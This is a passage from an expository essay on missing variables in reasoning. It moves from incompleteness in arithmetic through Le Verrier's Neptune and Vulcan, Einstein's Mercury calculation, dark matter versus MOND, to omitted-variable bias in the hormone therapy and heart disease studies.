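One outside check is to add vocabulary. Adding "is a square" to Presburger arithmetic is enough to define multiplication. Nieuwveld's *On Presburger Arithmetic Expanded with Prime Numbers* (2026) gives the short proof. The square of y is the square number s for which s + 2y + 1 is the next square. The product of x and y is then the number z for which (x + y)² = x² + y² + 2z.

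Nieuwveld also proved that adding the word "prime" makes the theory undecidable, meaning that no procedure can settle every sentence. Bateman, Jockusch and Woods had shown this in 1993, but only by assuming an unproved conjecture about primes. Since every complete formal system has a decision procedure, no formal system can prove exactly the truths about addition and primes. With the new word, a reasoner who could settle every question in Presburger arithmetic can ask, for example, whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. But the reasoner would find nothing in Presburger arithmetic that points to the new word, and has to take any axioms about it on trust.

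A useful word to add to Peano arithmetic is "true". Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define truth for all the sentences of arithmetic. If we add a symbol for truth and suitable axioms about it, we can prove that the axioms of Peano arithmetic are true and that the rules of logic preserve truth. It follows that 0 = 1 is not a theorem, so Peano arithmetic is consistent. However, anyone who seriously doubted its consistency would probably doubt the axioms about truth too.

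Another check is to use a stronger theory. Standard set theory proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent but, if it is itself consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of Peano arithmetic from weaker assumptions than those of set theory. He needed induction that continues past all the whole numbers, along a longer ordering, up to a point called ε₀. Peano arithmetic cannot prove that this induction is valid, so it has to be assumed.

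Stronger theories also settle questions that are not about consistency. In 1944 Reuben Goodstein proved that certain sequences of whole numbers, which can grow enormously at first, always reach 0. Kirby and Paris showed in 1982 that Peano arithmetic can state this theorem but cannot prove it.

A reasoner could also start with Peano arithmetic and keep adding consistency statements. It would first add the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The resulting theory cannot prove its own consistency, so the reasoner would add that statement too, and continue. After infinitely many steps, it would combine all the axioms so far, add the statement that the combined theory is consistent, and so on. Alan Turing studied such sequences in 1939 and found that for any true sentence of the form "every number passes this mechanical check", some sequence proves it at the first step after the infinite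 combination.

This result, which looks like a way around Gödel's theorems, depends on how one describes the axioms, as a simplified version of Turing's trick shows. A program lists the axioms of Peano arithmetic while testing whether each even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it finds an exception, it adds 0 = 1 to the list. If we add to Peano arithmetic the statement that the program's list is consistent, it follows immediately that there are no exceptions, because an exception would have made the list inconsistent.

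If there are in fact no exceptions, the program lists exactly the axioms of Peano arithmetic, so the new statement looks as safe as any other statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But nobody can know that the list is correct without already knowing there are no exceptions. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, make the same point about the definitions that Turing and Solomon Feferman used.

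In 1962 Feferman replaced the consistency statements with stronger statements that whatever the theory proves about any number is true. No theory of this kind can prove all such statements about itself. By Martin Löb's 1955 theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "if Peano arithmetic proves A, then A" only when it already proves A. Feferman showed that with the stronger statements, every true sentence of arithmetic is provable at some stage of some sequence. Pakhomov and colleagues found that the maximum number of stages needed depends only on how often the sentence alternates between "for every" and "there is". A deep theorem may therefore need no more stages than a trivial one of the same form.

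Feferman also found single sequences that eventually prove every truth of arithmetic, but *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) notes that identifying such a sequence is harder than identifying the truths. Feferman emphasised that the results have limited value for gaining knowledge. At every step, the reasoner must trust that the theory so far is consistent or proves only truths. At the infinite stages, the reasoner must also trust that the description of the axioms is correct.

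### Reasoners that are not formal theories

Gödel's theorems apply to consistent formal systems with enough arithmetic. A person has no fixed list of axioms, often changes their mind, and probably has some inconsistent beliefs, so the theorems do not show that a person must have a blind spot, though other arguments might.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that the theorems show human minds can do what no machine can. The physicist Roger Penrose later made similar arguments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is wide agreement that these arguments fail. Lucas claimed that for any consistent machine that can do arithmetic, there is a formula that it cannot prove but that we can see to be true. The usual reply, which goes back to Hilary Putnam in 1960, is that we can see the formula is true only if we can see that the machine is consistent, and for a complicated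 machine we generally can't. We know only that if the machine is consistent, the formula is true, and the machine can prove that too.

Gödel himself concluded more cautiously, in a 1951 lecture, that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems about whole-number equations that no human could ever solve. He believed the first, but accepted that his theorems did not prove it. Paul Benacerraf suggested in 1967 that a person might be a machine without being able to find out which one.

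The theorems also concern sentences that a theory can express but not prove, such as G in Peano arithmetic. A model with a missing variable cannot express what it lacks. The conservationist's model had no sentence about native plants, so it was more like Presburger arithmetic. Physicists who call a theory complete usually mean that it leaves out nothing physical, which has little to do with whether it settles every sentence of arithmetic.

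## The orbits of Uranus and Mercury

Presburger arithmetic never gives a wrong sum, so its users never meet a residual, a difference between prediction and observation. Newton's theory of gravity predicts where each planet will be on any date, and in the nineteenth century astronomers found that Uranus and Mercury were slightly away from their predicted positions. The calculations for Uranus had omitted a planet. Those for Mercury had not, but the law of gravity they relied on was wrong.

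### Uranus and the missing planet

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. Astronomers then found 17 earlier observations, going back to 1690, by people who had mistaken it for a star. No orbit fitted both the old observations and the new ones. Alexis Bouvard, who compiled tables of the planet's motion, blamed the old observations, but Uranus soon departed from his tables. *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) describes how the gap between the predicted and observed positions almost disappeared around 1830 and then grew larger than ever. The residuals were about 50 to 100 arcseconds, and 100 arcseconds is about an eighteenth of the Moon's apparent width.

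Some astronomers suggested that a comet had hit Uranus, but a single impact would not explain why the orbit kept changing. Neither a massive moon nor a resisting medium fitted the data. The two remaining ideas were that gravity worked differently so far from the Sun, or that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus.

Urbain Le Verrier took up the problem in Paris in 1845. *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (Laskar, 2017) quotes his view that changing the law of gravity was a last resort. He noted that people had blamed the law before and that closer study had always proved them wrong. He first recalculated the pulls of Jupiter and Saturn and reworked the old observations. The residuals shrank but remained much larger than the errors of observation.

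Astronomers usually start with a planet's mass and orbit and calculate how far it pulls its neighbours off course. Le Verrier had to start with the deviation in a neighbour's orbit and calculate the mass and orbit of the planet causing it.

1. He assumed that the unseen planet moved in the plane of the Earth's orbit, at about 38 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. The distance came from the Titius-Bode rule, a numerical pattern in the spacing of the planets with no basis in theory.
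2. He treated the planet's mass, position and orbit as unknowns. He also treated the orbit of Uranus as unknown, because astronomers had calculated it from positions that the unseen planet had already disturbed.
3. For any trial values of the unknowns, he could calculate where Uranus should have been on each date.
4. He looked for the values that made the remaining differences as small as possible.

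The orbit of Uranus had to be among the unknowns because an error in the assumed orbit had hidden most of Neptune's effect. According to a modern analysis that Krajnović summarises, Neptune's pull alone would have shifted Uranus by almost 550 arcseconds, but the orbital error produced a shift of about 500 arcseconds, and in the early 1800s the two nearly cancelled. Adjustable quantities in a model can absorb much of a missing variable's effect, and some omissions, like those in the medical studies of the next section, leave no residual.

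Neptune's direction was easier to find than its distance. Uranus moves faster than Neptune and overtook it in about 1822. Neptune pulled Uranus forwards before then and backwards afterwards, so the timing of the change showed roughly where Neptune was. Its distance was hard to separate from its mass, because a heavier planet further away would have a similar effect.

Le Verrier presented his final orbit on 31 August 1846. Including the new planet reduced the residuals to a few arcseconds. He wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory, who received the letter on 23 September and searched that night. Galle read out the positions of stars while a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, checked them against a new chart, until they reached an object that was not on the chart. It was 52 arcminutes, just under a degree, from the predicted place. By the next night it had moved, as a planet would.

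In England, John Couch Adams had independently done a similar calculation, but he did not publish it before the discovery, and his predictions varied by about 20 degrees. James Challis, searching from Cambridge, recorded the planet twice that August without recognising it.

Le Verrier chose his orbit to fit the motion of Uranus, without using any observations of the new planet, so Galle's sighting of it was independent evidence. A random guess along the plane of the planets would fall within a degree of its position about once in 180 tries, and changing the law of gravity instead would have given no reason to expect a planet there.

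The predicted orbits were much less accurate than the predicted position.

| | Le Verrier | Adams | Neptune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the Sun (Earth = 1) | 36.2 | 37.3 | 30.1 |
| Time for one orbit (years) | 217 | 227 | 165 |
| Mass (Earth = 1) | 36 | 50 | 17 |

The American mathematician Benjamin Peirce called the discovery of Neptune "a happy accident" and at first denied that the planet was disturbing Uranus's orbit. He changed his mind after using the orbit of Neptune's moon Triton to calculate the planet's mass. Le Verrier replied to his critics that he had placed Neptune a little too far away and made it a little too heavy, so the errors offset each other. His model therefore matched Uranus's observed positions to within a few arcseconds, even though it gave Neptune twice the right mass. If no one had seen Neptune through a telescope, he would have had no reason to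 doubt that mass.

Astronomers still find unseen objects this way. *Gaia Data Release 4* (Župić, 2026) lists 26 stars that appear to orbit with a black hole, 23 of them new discoveries. Each unseen companion has more than five times the Sun's mass and more than twice the visible star's, which rules out an ordinary star. Because these black holes give off no detectable light, this inference relies more on the law of gravity than Le Verrier's did once Galle had seen Neptune.

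### Mercury and the planet Vulcan

In Newton's theory, a planet alone with the Sun would follow the same ellipse forever. The pull of other planets slowly turns the ellipse, so the perihelion, the point closest to the Sun, moves around the Sun. In 1859 Le Verrier calculated that Mercury's perihelion should advance by 527 arcseconds a century. He compared the theory with 21 observations of Mercury crossing the face of the Sun between 1697 and 1848, and found errors of up to several minutes. When he added 38 arcseconds a century to the motion of the perihelion, the theory matched every crossing to within a second. *On the first determination of Mercury's perihelion advance* (2011) gives later estimates of 41.24 arcseconds by Simon Newcomb and 43.03 by Gerald Clemence. At either rate, the extra motion would take about three million years to go once around the Sun.

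Le Verrier considered whether Venus was a tenth heavier than assumed, but the extra mass would have changed the tilt of the Earth's axis faster than astronomers observed. He concluded that there was probably a planet or a swarm of smaller bodies inside Mercury's orbit.

That December Edmond Lescarbault, a doctor and amateur astronomer, wrote to Le Verrier that he had seen something cross the Sun in March. Le Verrier arrived at his house unannounced on New Year's Eve, questioned him, examined his instruments, and then reported the sighting to the Academy of Sciences. The supposed planet became known as Vulcan. *Prehistory of Transit Searches* (2018) mentions a list of such sightings, dated from 1761 to 1865, but Vulcan does not exist. According to *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022), it would have needed 1.6 times Mercury's mass, and people might have seen it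 in antiquity.

The search for Vulcan was also an outside check, but it took much longer to give a clear answer. Galle found Neptune in one night. An astronomer who failed to see Vulcan could suppose that it was lost in the Sun's glare or was a swarm of bodies too small to see.

The American astronomer Asaph Hall tried changing the law instead. In Newton's law, gravity weakens with the square of the distance. As *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (2024) explains, Hall showed that replacing the exponent 2 with 2.00000016 would account for the unexplained turning of Mercury's orbit. For a nearly circular orbit, the change adds a turn of about 180° × 0.00000016, or 0.104 arcseconds, per orbit. Mercury completes 415 orbits a century, so the added turn comes to 43 arcseconds a century. But Hall had chosen the exponent to produce this result. The same exponent would also have turned the Moon's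 orbit by nearly 140 extra arcseconds a century, which Ernest Brown's work on the Moon's motion ruled out in 1903.

### Einstein's 43 arcseconds

Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity replaced the force of gravity with the curvature of space and time. It adds one small term to Newton's equation for a planet's orbit. The term matters most close to the Sun, and it prevents the ellipse from closing exactly. Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, translate the paper of November 1915 in which Einstein derived the extra turn per orbit, in radians:

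ε = 24π³a² / (T²c²(1 − e²)).

Here a is half the length of the ellipse, T is the time for one orbit, e measures how much the orbit's shape differs from a circle, and c is the speed of light, 2.998 × 10⁸ metres per second. For Mercury, a is 5.791 × 10¹⁰ metres, T is 87.97 days (7.601 × 10⁶ seconds) and e is 0.2056.

1. The top of the fraction, 24π³a², is 2.496 × 10²⁴.
2. The bottom is 5.192 × 10³⁰ × 0.9577 = 4.973 × 10³⁰.
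3. Dividing gives 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians, or 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit.
4. A century has 36,525 days, so Mercury completes 415.2 orbits, and the total is 43.0 arcseconds.

Astronomers at the time estimated the discrepancy at 45 arcseconds, give or take 5. Unlike Hall, Einstein had no number to adjust, because astronomers and physicists had already measured every quantity in the formula. *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (2022) notes that Einstein told the mathematician David Hilbert he had derived the result "without any guiding hypotheses".

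The formula did less well for the Earth and Mars, giving 4 arcseconds and 1 arcsecond a century, while astronomers had reported 11 and 9. Einstein thought the reported figures were unreliable because it is hard to locate the perihelion of a nearly circular orbit. This was reasonable, but it meant that he trusted the residual for Mercury and set aside the other two.

The paper that explained Mercury's orbit also predicted that starlight grazing the Sun would bend by 1.7 arcseconds, twice Einstein's earlier figure. He had known about Mercury for years, so a sceptic could suspect that he had looked for a theory to explain it, but nobody had yet measured the bending of starlight. British expeditions did so during the eclipse of 1919 and found that the new figure was about right.

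### Duhem on failed predictions

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that no experiment can test a single hypothesis in isolation. Newton's law on its own predicts nothing about Uranus. To get a prediction, an astronomer must also assume a list of bodies and their masses, the absence of other forces, and the accuracy of the instruments. If L is the law and A₁, A₂ and so on are the other assumptions, the reasoning is:

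1. If L, A₁, A₂ and all the rest are true, Uranus will be at a certain place.
2. Uranus is not at that place.
3. So at least one of L, A₁, A₂ and the rest is false.

A residual can show that something is wrong, but logic does not determine whether an object is missing or the law is false. Le Verrier faced this kind of evidence twice, in the orbits of Uranus and Mercury, and both times he proposed another body. *Dark Matter in Zwicky's Cosmology* (2026) observes that people now call Neptune a great prediction and Vulcan an ad hoc hypothesis (one invented just to remove a problem), but that Le Verrier had no way to tell them apart.

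How scientists respond to a failed prediction also depends on the size of the error. In 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso used a draft of general relativity to calculate the shift in Mercury's orbit. They first got 1,821 arcseconds a century because they had made the Sun ten times too heavy. The corrected figure was 18. Einstein kept working on the draft for two more years. Janssen and Renn consider this perfectly rational, since it was disappointing that the theory explained less than half of the discrepancy, but the theory would have been refuted if it had really predicted 1,800.

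Duhem's argument doesn't show how to find the false assumption, but astronomers often can by checking each candidate's other consequences. A planet should be visible, a heavier Venus would affect the Earth's tilt, and a new exponent would affect the Moon. Astronomers can eliminate candidates this way, but the last one left is right only if the list included the true explanation. Duhem saw this problem too, and Konstantinou's notes *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"* (2022) include his question, "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?"

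### Theories nobody has thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford built an argument on this worry in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006).

1. Scientists often accept a fundamental theory because they have ruled out every rival they can think of.
2. This method is reliable only if the true theory is likely to be among those they have considered.
3. Scientists in the past repeatedly failed to think of the theories that later replaced theirs, even though, as Votsis puts it in a review of the book, the evidence of the time supported those theories about equally well.
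4. So today's scientists are probably also missing serious alternatives.

In 1859 astronomers could consider explaining the anomaly in Mercury's orbit with an unseen planet, a swarm of small bodies, a heavier Venus or a different force law. Nobody had a theory that connected gravity with the curvature of space, which Riemann had lectured on only five years earlier. Stanford's argument gives scientists a reason to suspect that their theory is missing something even when its predictions match their observations, but it doesn't help them work out what is missing.

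Scientific realists hold that successful theories are at least approximately true, and Chakravartty (2007) defends this view against Stanford in *What you don't know can't hurt you*. Realists often reply that new theories keep the best-tested parts of old ones. Einstein's equations reduce to Newton's as a first approximation, so relativity hardly changes the calculation that led to Neptune. Stanford answers that this defence achieves little if scientists can identify the lasting parts only after the old theory has been replaced. Newtonians would surely have counted the force of gravity among the best-tested parts of their theory, but Einstein's theory has no such force.

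*A conceptual problem for Stanford’s New Induction* objects that nobody has precisely defined which unconceived alternatives are relevant. This matters because a rival that differs only in a minor detail would not threaten realism. In *Historical Inductions, Unconceived Alternatives, and Unconceived Objections*, Mizrahi applies the same argument to philosophy. Philosophers have often failed to think of serious objections to their own views, so by the same reasoning nobody should believe Stanford's kind of antirealism either. But someone could accept this consequence and be less confident about both science and philosophy.

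Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger argue in *The No Alternatives Argument* (2015) that a failure to find rivals can support a theory. If scientists have searched hard and found none, there may be few to find, and a theory with few possible rivals is more likely to be right. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the failure raises the theory's probability at least slightly.

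The size of the increase depends on how likely scientists were to miss any rivals that exist. Suppose, as an invented example, that a theory has either no rivals or nine, with equal probability. It is certainly right if it has none and has a one in ten chance of being right if it has nine, so its overall probability is 55 percent. Scientists then search for rivals and find none. If they had a 50 percent chance of missing all nine, the theory's probability rises to 70 percent. If they had a 99 percent chance, it rises only to 55.2 percent. Stanford's historical cases suggest that the chance of missing rivals is high for fundamental theories, in which case the argument is valid but weak.

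### Dark matter or a different law of gravity

Astronomers now face a similar choice about galaxies. A star moving at speed v in a circle of radius r around the centre of a galaxy has an acceleration of v²/r. If nearly all of the galaxy's mass M lies inside the star's orbit, Newton's law gives an acceleration of GM/r², where G is the gravitational constant. So v² = GM/r, and stars further out should move more slowly. In many galaxies the speed stays roughly constant instead. Most astronomers attribute this to dark matter, which has gravity but gives off no light.

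In 1983 Mordehai Milgrom proposed changing Newton's law, in a theory called modified Newtonian dynamics, or MOND. Its predictions differ from Newton's below an acceleration a₀ of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared, at which an object starting from rest would take about 260 years to reach one metre per second. Far below this threshold, the acceleration is the square root of the product of a₀ and Newton's value. For a circular orbit, this gives v²/r = √(GMa₀)/r. The distance r cancels, leaving v⁴ = GMa₀, so the speed is the same at every distance.

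The review *Dark Matter* (2024) compares the two explanations to Neptune and Vulcan. It favours dark matter because no convincing change to gravity reproduces all the anomalies. Triton Station's *Why the search for particle dark matter is really hopeless, part 2* (2026), however, argues that no dark matter model naturally explains why galaxies follow MOND's pattern so closely. *Dark Matter in Zwicky's Cosmology* notes that each side accuses the other of being ad hoc.

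Two results from 2026 are problems for MOND. Quanta Magazine's *Triplet of ‘Ghostly’ Galaxies Hints at What Dark Matter Is — and Isn’t* (2026) describes three galaxies with very little dark matter, perhaps because a collision separated it from their gas. MOND has difficulty explaining them because a modified law of gravity would apply to every galaxy. Frontier's *Modified Newtonian Dynamics and galaxy clusters* (2026) summarises work by Françoise Combes on 106 galaxy clusters, in which MOND required 4 to 10 times less mass than Newton's law but still some unseen matter. Combes suggests this could be ordinary matter such as cold gas or dead stars. So Newton's law could be wrong and the list of objects could also be incomplete.

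A better test would use objects that dark matter hardly affects. Pairs of stars thousands of times further apart than the Earth and the Sun have accelerations low enough for MOND to matter, and there is too little dark matter nearby to disturb them. According to *Estimator forensics for the wide-binary gravity test* (2026), MOND predicts gravity 1.35 to 1.40 times as strong as Newton's theory does, which would make the stars move up to about 18 percent faster relative to each other.

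*Detection of Gravitational Anomaly at Low Acceleration* (Kyu-Hyun Chae and others, 2026) reported that gravity was about 1.6 times Newton's value in 36 such pairs. *No Gravitational Anomaly in Wide Binaries from Forward Modeling of 3D Orbits* (Saad and Ting, 2026) reanalysed the same pairs and found a ratio of 1.00, with an upper margin of 0.24, so MOND's prediction fits poorly but remains possible. The results differ because Saad and Ting treated the size of each orbit as a separate unknown. When they instead calculated it from the stars' apparent separation, they got 1.56. *On the Proper 3D Modeling of Orbits in Wide Binary Gravity Tests* (Chae, Park and Yoon, 2026) disputes the reanalysis, using a method that also treats orbit size as a separate unknown.

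Other studies mostly favour Newton. *Orbital Parameters for 64 Wide Binary Systems* (2026) found no anomaly, and *A Quality Framework for Testing Gravity with Wide Binaries* (2026) found Newton's law up to 1,500 times more likely than MOND in its cleanest sample. The second paper also warns that an undetected third star close to one of the pair can imitate a change in gravity. The test meant to settle Le Verrier's problem therefore has the same problem, since a pair moving faster than Newton's law predicts could mean either a different law or an unseen star. *Revisiting Data Quality Control and Multiple-star Modeling in Wide Binary Gravity Tests* (2026) allowed for such stars and still reported an anomaly.

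The European Space Agency's Gaia telescope supplied the positions and motions for most of these studies, and better data have just arrived. Observatoire de Paris' *Gaia DR4* (2026) announced the telescope's fourth catalogue, based on 66 months of observations, on 2 December 2026. *Estimator forensics for the wide-binary gravity test* had set a protocol for the new data in August, before anyone could adjust the method to suit the result.

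## Missing variables in the studies of hormone therapy and heart disease

Neptune pulled Uranus off its predicted path, so astronomers had a residual to explain. In a statistical study, a missing variable can distort the answer without leaving such a residual, because the analyst fits the model to data the variable has already affected.

Suppose that an outcome Y depends on a measured factor X and an unmeasured factor U:

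Y = βX + γU + noise.

Here β is the effect of X on Y, γ is the effect of U on Y, and the noise is unrelated to either factor. An analyst who has never thought of U fits a straight line to X and Y alone. With plenty of data, the result is

fitted slope = β + γ × Cov(X, U) / Var(X).

The variance, Var(X), measures how widely X is spread. The covariance, Cov(X, U), measures how much X and U vary together. Statisticians call the added term omitted-variable bias. It is zero if U has no effect on Y or is uncorrelated with X. Otherwise, a larger sample makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

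For example, suppose X has no effect on Y, Y equals U, and X equals U plus independent noise. If U and the noise each have variance 1, then Cov(X, U) is 1 and Var(X) is 2, so the fitted slope is 0.5. The analyst will expect raising X by 10 to raise Y by 5, but it would not change Y.

Least squares, the standard method of fitting, always chooses the line that makes the residuals uncorrelated with X. A careful analyst who plotted the residuals to look for a trend would therefore find none, whether or not U existed.

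If the variables follow normal distributions (bell curves), no other test on X and Y alone can reveal U either. Two jointly normal variables are completely described by their averages, variances and covariance. In the example, Var(X) is 2, Var(Y) is 1 and Cov(X, Y) is 1. The same values can arise in a world with no missing variable, where each unit of X raises Y by 0.5 and the rest of the variation in Y comes from independent noise with a variance of 0.5. The covariance is then 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the variance of Y is 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 = 1. Any data set on X and Y is equally probable in both worlds, which differ only in what happens when somebody changes X.

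Other distributions can reveal more about U. If one coin toss sets U to +1 or −1 and another does the same for the noise in X, then X is −2, 0 or 2, and the fitted slope is still 0.5. The line predicts Y perfectly when X is −2 or 2, but misses by exactly 1 whenever X is 0. The size of the residuals therefore depends on X, and this pattern is a trace of U. Even so, the analyst could explain it without U by supposing that Y is noisier when X is near zero.

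### The Nurses' Health Study and the Women's Health Initiative

Hormone therapy replaces some of the oestrogen that a woman's body stops making at menopause. Women who still have a uterus usually take a second hormone, a progestin, because oestrogen alone can cause cancer in the lining of the uterus. In the 1990s many doctors expected the treatment to prevent heart disease. Much of their evidence came from observational studies, in which researchers record what people choose to do and what happens to them afterwards.

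One of the largest was the Nurses' Health Study, which sent questionnaires to American nurses every two years. *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy and Primary Prevention* (Grodstein, Manson and colleagues, 2000) reports on 70,533 women followed between 1976 and 1996, of whom 1,258 had a heart attack or died of coronary disease. Women taking hormones had 0.54 times the risk of women of the same age who had never taken them. The women taking hormones also smoked less and were leaner. Adjusting for these and other risk factors raised the figure to 0.61, and adding diet, vitamins, aspirin and exercise raised it to 0.64.

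Each adjustment moves something out of U and into the model. Both adjustments moved the estimate towards 1, which would mean no effect, and the data could not show how much further it would have moved if the questionnaires had covered more. Grodstein and colleagues noted that nurses all have medical knowledge and access to care, and found almost identical results when they looked only at women who saw a doctor regularly, or only at women with no known risk factors. They concluded that differences in lifestyle probably did not explain the lower risk. The subgroup check was sensible, but a hidden factor that varied as much within these subgroups as in the whole study would have biased all the results alike.

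*Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators, 2002) reports a trial of 16,608 women aged 50 to 79, part of a large American research programme called the Women's Health Initiative. The investigators randomly assigned 8,506 women to a daily pill of oestrogen and progestin and 8,102 to a placebo. They had planned to continue for 8.5 years but stopped after an average of 5.2, because the breast cancer risk had crossed a preset limit and the overall harms exceeded the benefits.

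Women assigned to hormones developed coronary heart disease at a higher rate than the others, with a hazard ratio (the ratio of the two rates) of 1.29. The 95 percent confidence interval, a range that allows for chance, was 1.02 to 1.63. The absolute increase was small, at 7 more cases a year for every 10,000 women. However, earlier observational studies had suggested a reduction of 40 to 50 percent. The trial was much stronger evidence against a benefit that large than for harm, because the interval barely excluded a ratio of 1, which would mean no effect, and a wider interval that allowed for repeated testing included it.

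### Women who had already started

The Nurses' Health Study found that women taking the combined treatment had 1.45 times the usual risk of stroke, close to the trial's estimate of 1.41. This counts against an obvious explanation for the study's heart disease results, that women who chose hormones were healthier in ways nobody had measured. If they had been healthier in general, the study should have underestimated their risk of stroke as well.

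In *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008) reanalyzed the nurses' data as a sequence of trials, each comparing women who had just started combined therapy with women who had not. The table shows their results beside the earlier ones.

| Analysis | Comparison | Relative risk or hazard ratio for coronary disease (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
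| Grodstein and colleagues | Current users and never-users | 0.61 (0.52–0.71) |
| Women's Health Initiative trial | Assigned to hormones and to placebo | 1.29 (1.02–1.63) |
| Hernán and colleagues, first two years | Starters and non-starters | 1.42 (0.92–2.20) |
| Hernán and colleagues, whole follow-up | Starters and non-starters | 0.96 (0.78–1.18) |
| Hernán and colleagues, within 10 years of menopause | Starters and non-starters | 0.84 (0.61–1.14) |
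| Hernán and colleagues, later than that | Starters and non-starters | 1.12 (0.84–1.48) |

They concluded that the length of follow-up and the time since menopause could explain most of the disagreement with the trial. Unmeasured differences between the women may have contributed, but the new analysis included the same nurses, with the same unmeasured differences, and its results were much closer to the trial's. The confidence intervals are wide, so some bias may remain.

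Time since starting a treatment matters because the people most easily harmed by it can be gone from the treated group before a study begins. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) uses the hormone studies as an example of this bias, called "depletion of susceptibles".

1. Of 10,000 women who start hormones and 10,000 who don't, 1,000 in each group are frail. Only frail women have heart attacks.
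2. Without hormones, a frail woman has a 10 percent chance of a heart attack each year. Hormones raise this to 40 percent in the first year and make no difference afterwards.
3. In the first year, 400 users and 100 non-users have heart attacks.
4. A study then recruits everyone who has not had one. That gives 9,600 users, of whom 600 are frail, and 9,900 non-users, of whom 900 are frail.
5. In the second year, 60 of the users (0.63 percent) and 90 of the non-users (0.91 percent) have heart attacks.

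The study finds that hormone users have a 31 percent lower risk than non-users, although hormones protected nobody and caused 300 extra heart attacks in the year before the study began.

Grodstein and colleagues looked for early harm. Women who had used hormones for less than a year had only 0.40 times the usual risk, though this estimate was based on nine cases. But the researchers took each woman's hormone use from the questionnaire at the start of a two-year period, so a woman who began treatment a month later and had a heart attack before the next questionnaire counted as a non-user. They acknowledged that this limited what they could learn about the first months of treatment.

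A warning had come in 1998 from the Heart and Estrogen/progestin Replacement Study, a randomised trial in 2,763 women who already had heart disease. The review *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* gives its hazard ratio as 1.52 in the first year, 0.67 in the fourth and fifth, and 0.99 overall. The 0.67 may partly reflect depletion too, since randomisation balances the groups only at the start.

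The Women's Health Initiative also followed women who had chosen for themselves whether to take hormones. In *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease*, Prentice, Langer and colleagues compared the trial's results with those from 53,054 of these women, a third of whom were taking oestrogen and progestin. Once they allowed for time since starting therapy and for measured differences between the women, the two sets of results for coronary disease were similar.

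An important missing variable was therefore the date a woman started hormone therapy, not a hidden trait. The original comparison left that date out, although the nurses' questionnaires had asked about hormone use all along. Analysts could have found the problem without a trial, much as people could have found the blind spot before Mariotte, but the trial gave them a strong reason to look.

### Evidence and regulation up to 2026

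The trial's average result also does not show whether the effect varied with age. Participants were 63 years old on average, and only a third were under 60, whereas most women who take hormones start around menopause. Many researchers now think the treatment is safer for the heart when women start early. *Conjugated equine estrogens and coronary heart disease* reports a hazard ratio of 0.95 overall but 0.63 for women in their fifties in the Women's Health Initiative's separate trial of oestrogen alone. The confidence interval for the younger women ran from 0.36 to 1.08, so a large benefit and no benefit are both plausible.

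Trials and observational studies have continued to give different results for heart attacks. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy* pooled 26 trials and 47 observational studies published between 2000 and 2019. The observational studies showed a 21 percent lower risk of heart attack among hormone users, while the trials showed a 14 percent higher risk of stroke. Both showed more blood clots. The women in the trials were older and sicker, so age and health could explain some of the difference.

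*FDA to remove boxed warnings from hormone therapies for menopause* (Eglovitch, 2025) reported that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) planned to remove its most prominent warnings from these treatments, after an expert panel met that July. In February 2026 the FDA approved new labels for six products, without the boxed statements on cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and dementia. It cited randomised studies in which women who started treatment within ten years of menopause had fewer fractures and lower mortality. It approved new labels for three more products on 30 October, though warnings about cardiovascular disease and breast cancer remain elsewhere on those labels (EconoTimes, *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches*, 2026). The same month, CBS News' *New guidelines back use of hormone therapy for menopause, perimenopause symptoms* (2026) reported that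 a leading organisation of American obstetricians and gynaecologists now recommends the treatment for many women with common symptoms. The advice from the 2002 trial was against using the combined pill to prevent heart disease, which is a different purpose from relieving hot flushes.

Swain's *Contemporary hormone therapy does not worsen cardiovascular risk* (November 2026) describes a long-term study of women aged 45 to 59 in which hormone users had no higher risk of heart attack, stroke, blood clots or death. Emarat Al Youm's *العلاج الهرموني للنساء قبل الـ 60 لا يضر بالقلب* (2026) puts the number of women at 52,330. A large sample alone does not protect this kind of study from omitted-variable bias. *Long-term systemic outcomes of postmenopausal hormone replacement therapy by age at menopause*, a cohort study that followed women from the start of treatment, reports that its medical records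 lacked full data on income, lifestyle and family history.

Hernán's approach, called target trial emulation, is now a standard way to avoid mistakes of timing. Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, argues that the name overstates what the method can do, because careful timing cannot balance factors that nobody recorded. In one set of emulations of trials chosen because they looked feasible to copy, 34 percent of the estimates did not agree with the trial's. The nurses' data were therefore a favourable case, and agreement in that case does not show that unmeasured factors are usually harmless.

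### When a hidden cause leaves a trace

Two variables may reveal nothing about a hidden cause, but more variables sometimes do. Charles Spearman, an English psychologist, found a famous example in the early twentieth century. He thought that a single factor, general intelligence, lay behind people's scores on different tests. Suppose that four scores each depend on one hidden factor plus independent noise, and that their correlations with the factor are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The correlation between any two scores is then the product of their correlations with the factor. Writing r₁₂ for the correlation between scores 1 and 2, the four scores can be split into pairs in three ways:

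- r₁₂ × r₃₄ = 0.72 × 0.42 = 0.3024
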